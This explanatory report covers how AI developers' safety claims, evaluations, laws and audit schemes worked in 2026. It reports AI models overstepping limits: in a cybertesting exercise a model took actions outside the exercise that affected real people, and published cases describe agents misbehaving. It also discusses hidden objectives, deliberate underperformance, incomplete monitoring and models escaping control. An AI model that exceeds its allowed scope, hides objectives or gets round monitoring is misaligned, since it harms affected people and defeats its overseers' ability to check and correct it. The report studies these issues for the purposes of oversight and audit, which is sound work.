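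A separate incident happened during a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These incidents don't clearly refute Anthropic's earlier claims. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described the last two. If this explanation is right, the incidents are compatible with the claim that Opus 4.6 had no coherent dangerous goals, but they show that a model can cause real harm without such goals.

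They also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Raising the rating after a surprise is sensible, but if the same arguments can support either rating, an outsider can't learn much from the difference.

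The August report also corrected an earlier claim about safeguards. Anthropic had found a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The claim stayed wrong for that long even though it is much easier to check whether a filter is switched on than whether a model has a hidden objective.

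METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

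### When the tests become too easy

A claim that a model can't do something needs tests that the model fails, and METR is running short of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on the kinds of mistakes the model made, such as misreading subtle instructions, and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) said it was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. These expert opinions are reasonable, but they are much harder for an outsider to check than a list of failed tasks.

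AISI had a similar experience with its hacking tests. These use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

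AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
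| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% in this setup, at the 95% confidence level. The setup was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching it.
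- A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login details.
- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems. This left less to search but also fewer ways in.

The first three conditions helped the models, so the Astra models' success is weaker evidence that they could break into a real company, especially from outside. Sol failed even with this help, which makes its failure stronger evidence that it could not.

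That failure still supports only the narrow claim that Sol did not solve Zero Energy in AISI's setup in 2026. It doesn't show that Sol can't carry out serious cyberattacks. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and Sol did better in other tests. In the security company Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol had a 17% success rate on challenges rated hard, compared with 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the challenges rated elite, the hardest group.

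### How long an inability claim lasts

An inability result applies to one model, in one setup, on one date. A developer can extend it to later models only by predicting how fast they will improve, and recent predictions have been too low. AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8-fold over a year and the second about 5.9-fold, so a developer who scheduled its next test using the first would have tested too late.

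A better approach is to state when a claim expires. DeepMind limited its case to four months, and Anthropic listed assumptions that had to remain true for its 2026 Opus 4.6 report to cover later models. METR noticed that the list left out an assumption from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. That assumption mattered because another company might have weaker safeguards, and sabotage at other AI developers was one of the 2026 report's eight routes to catastrophe.

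Even a careful risk report can be out of date by the time anyone has checked it. Anthropic gave METR its Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026, and METR published its review on 12 March. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic staff had been able to use an early version of a more capable model, Mythos Preview, since 24 February. Anthropic published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

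### What published incidents leave out

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. Whether such a case contradicts an earlier claim depends on the claim's wording. OpenAI's claims about biological weapons and hacking were mostly about ability, and misbehavior refutes a claim about ability only if the agent does something the developer said it couldn't do. A claim that catastrophic risk is low can still be true after many minor incidents, although they should reduce confidence in it. But one clear violation refutes a claim that an agent always stays within its permissions.

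The number 19 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. AISI's figure of 9 in 43 is a rate, so readers can compare it with another model's rate in the same test. A count of published cases can rise because agents behave worse, because more people use them, or because the company gets better at finding and reporting problems. A company that reports no cases may have safer agents or may not be looking for problems.

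Incomplete monitoring limits what misbehaviour a company can find. At the time of the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic monitored about 10% of the activity in its coding tool, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If that 10% was a random sample, a type of misbehaviour that happened ten times had a 35% chance of never appearing in it. The monitor could also fail to recognise misbehaviour that did appear. A model with a hidden objective could behave well until a rare opportunity arose, so good behaviour in the first weeks of use is weak evidence that it has no such objective.

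Companies also have some control over what outsiders publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, but asked for only one small wording change to protect confidential information. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. For the November review on automated research, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the missing information mattered to METR's findings.

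## What laws and audit schemes ask developers to show

Until recently, AI developers decided what to claim about their models and who could check those claims. Governments have begun to make some of these decisions, and a few are also setting rules for the people who do the checking.

### An inventory of 21 laws and guidelines

Seth and Sankarapu compared what such rules call for with what outsiders can check. Their inventory covers 17 laws, standards and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. It also includes four entries for comparison: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and AI developers' own safety frameworks.

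For each entry, they judged how much access to a model an outsider would need in order to produce the evidence that the instrument accepts. They used a scale with five levels:

- **Behavioural:** sending prompts and reading the outputs
- **Outside-the-box:** reading documents about the model as well
- **Grey-box:** seeing some internals, such as activations, usually under a confidentiality agreement
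- **White-box:** seeing the weights, training data and training process
- **State-embedded:** inspection by officials with legal powers

They then compared this with the access that evaluators such as AISI and METR routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call any shortfall the "audit gap". An entry is green if there is no gap, amber if secure access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would require access that outside evaluators don't have at scale.

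Sixteen entries were rated amber and three red, and the UN resolution got no colour. (The text mentions four red entries because it counts SB 1047 twice.) Singapore's AI Verify got the best rating, a mix of green and amber. Seth and Sankarapu credit it for covering only claims that tests of a model's outputs can settle, such as limits on bias. It is partly amber because it doesn't measure hidden objectives or deception.

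That is a fair reason to rate AI Verify highly, but it also means a framework can score well by requiring little. The inventory also codes AI Verify's evidence as purely behavioural, which is odd because most of the checklist's entries require documents.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly a matter of judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 entries against primary legal texts. To test how much the judgement calls matter, they recoded five debatable amber entries as green for claims that tests can settle. At least 17 of the 21 entries still had a gap for some type of claim.

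More seriously, the colours don't follow the stated rule. Nine entries need only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so all nine should be green, but eight are amber. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 have the same access code, behavioural plus documents, but Article 55 is amber and SB 53 is red. The colours seem to depend on both the evidence a law accepts and what Seth and Sankarapu think it presupposes about models.

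### What Article 55 and SB 53 require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The duty to mitigate means developers must reduce risks as well as report on them, but the article does not require them to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden objective.

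The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, comes closer to requiring an absence claim. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, are acceptable before they go ahead with it. A developer could justify its decision by arguing that the model is incapable of the harm, but it could also argue that its safeguards are good enough.

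SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, so the developer has to address that possibility. But a developer that honestly wrote "we could not rule this out" would still meet the disclosure requirement.

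SB 53 makes it riskier for developers to carelessly claim that a risk is absent, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

So neither law requires proof of absence. Seth and Sankarapu's notes on SB 53 are inconsistent about this. They list reports as the explicit requirement and absence as an "implicit technical assumption", but then include the "absence of hidden objectives" among the claims that the law requires. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This mistake is worrying because SB 53 is one of the four entries that Seth and Sankarapu checked against the legal text.

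Their reply to part of this is that their colours show whether an outsider could verify the underlying claim, not whether a developer has complied with the law. They also accept that many regulators deliberately ask for good processes because nobody can verify the outcome.

The "expectation gap" in financial auditing, the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of accounts expect from them, may describe the problem better. Someone who hears that a model complies with SB 53 may well assume that California has confirmed it is safe. They would then misunderstand what the report means, even if the law asked for nothing impossible.

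Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits Seth and Sankarapu's argument better. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but it doesn't define how accurate that interpretation has to be. A developer could provide a map of which words influenced an answer, which might satisfy a lenient reading of the law without showing how the model reached the answer.

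### What developers' own frameworks commit them to

SB 53 allows a developer to be fined for breaking its own framework, so the law is only as demanding as the framework's promises. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

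Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. That figure is more useful than the median because it compares companies with what some of them already promise rather than with much older industries.

The scores on evidence and assumptions were among the worst:

| What the framework should include | Highest score | Other results |
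| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence that measures against loss of control meet their targets | 50% (OpenAI) | The other 11 scored 10% or less |
| The assumptions that those measures depend on | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Reasons why the company's thresholds keep risk within its limits | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Six scored 10% or less |
| Reasons to think that elicitation matches what attackers could do | 90% (OpenAI) | Five scored 0% |
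| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All 12 scored 0% |

Even the 50% scores are generous. OpenAI got its score on evidence by describing what its measures should achieve, rather than by showing that they achieve it. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its measures depend on assumptions, such as those about how a model is inclined to behave, but didn't list the assumptions for any particular measure. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish this kind of information.

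The scores rate written commitments, so a company with good practices but a vague document scores badly. They also measure whether a commitment exists, not its quality. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring.

A vaguely worded framework is hard to violate. For example, one xAI commitment said the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, so an auditor could confirm compliance whether or not xAI shut anything down.

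### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit provides. They call the steps AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give an example of what an auditor might conclude at each one:

| Level | Access, time and rough cost | Example conclusion | What the audit could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Prompts and outputs, plus some documents; weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of tests found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment by the company |
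| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some internals, internal records and staff interviews; months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 (high) | Full access and continuous monitoring; years; several million dollars a year | The company did no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring systems; tampered hardware |
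| AAL-4 (very high) | AAL-3 plus hardware checks and surprise inspections; continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

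The levels mainly measure how far an auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company says, while an AAL-4 audit should catch a company that is trying to deceive. Detecting deception is valuable, but a company can be completely honest and still not know that its model has a hidden objective. Auditors would look for models that underperform on purpose from AAL-2 onwards, and would study the models' internals in depth at AAL-3. These methods have the same limits whether an auditor or a developer uses them.

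Only the AAL-1 example is about what a model can do, and it states a lack of evidence for an ability, which doesn't establish that the ability is absent. The AAL-3 example does claim that something is absent, but the claim is about the company. Auditors can check it by comparing the company's records with the chips it has, because large training runs use a lot of computing power. They have no similar way to account for everything a model might be trying to do.

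### Who checks the checkers

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. In its September 2025 roadmap, it chose to start with professionals. A consortium would spend its first year on foundations, such as a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills, before certification began. Certification would show that a person is competent to do AI assurance, not that any particular system is safe.

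The roadmap gives good reasons for not certifying processes yet. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so a certificate could suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certification is also slow. The roadmap cites a survey in which approval under a major cyber security scheme took six months to a year on average, and AI models can improve a great deal in that time.

Singapore accredits firms that test AI systems. AI Verify Foundation, which runs the country's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, approved five firms in October 2026, including PwC Singapore and Resaro, according to AsiaOne. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing. It means the foundation vouches for a firm's ability to do those tests well. The firm itself would sign a report on a particular application, stating, for example, that the application gave inaccurate answers in 3% of test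 cases.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditor would most naturally sign a statement that the developer followed its published safety framework. This would be a process check, and it would mean little if the framework were as vague as many of those that Stelling and colleagues scored.

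Audits are promised much sooner under the White House accord, which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the deadlines the White House published in December. Each company has agreed that by the end of December 2026 it will set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a plan with dates for its technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, and each company will try to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to check compliance.

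The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Companies must also hire an auditor a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a developer's safety controls work. This is more useful than checking whether the company followed its policy, but the auditor still needs to know what the controls are supposed to stop and how often. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is reasonable.

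Auditors will find it hard to stay independent with so few clients. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its revenue, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor paid equally by the accord's six signatories and by no one else would get about 17% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues want new ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

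### Whether to audit absence claims now

The best argument for auditing absence claims now is that developers already rely on them, as Google did when it judged the risk from Gemini 3 Pro. If auditors don't examine these claims, everyone else has only the developer's opinion to go on. Brundage and colleagues think even an AAL-1 audit provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, which led Anthropic to improve the report, supports this view.

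Auditors also need practice. Brundage and colleagues want early pilots of AAL-3 and AAL-4 because the methods won't mature without them. Seth and Sankarapu are much more pessimistic about current evidence, but they also want to test internal evidence in voluntary pilots.

The argument for waiting is that a weak audit can do more harm than none. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Seth and Sankarapu worry that once regulators accept weak evidence, later laws will copy the same standard, though they present this as plausible, not proven. They add that a developer could train a model to pass a particular internal test without making it safer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticises a proposed US federal framework because its requirements for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend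 on unstated prerequisites.

Auditors could avoid some of the difficulty by examining safeguards instead. A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model before it did serious damage. This claim could be true whether or not the model is misaligned, and auditors can test it by having people or other models try to get past the monitoring. The result still depends on the attackers being as capable as the model, but a failure is easy to recognise. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such evidence is useful but say it does not show whether the model itself has a dangerous property.

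Much of the disagreement is about what auditors should attest to. They can examine the evidence that a model lacks a capability or hidden objective without certifying that it does. For a claim that a model can't carry out a given kind of cyberattack, an auditor could state how much effort went into elicitation, whether scores were still rising when the tests ended, and which assumptions the conclusion depends on. For hidden objectives, an auditor could report how often the same methods found objectives that researchers had planted in similar models. Auditors could make both statements today, and a regulator would learn more from them than from a statement that the auditor found "no evidence of" the capability or objective.

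This works only if auditors are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion when they lack sufficient evidence, and they then state this in their report. AI auditors need the same option, especially for a claim that a model has no hidden objective. The accord's six companies could include that option in the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December.
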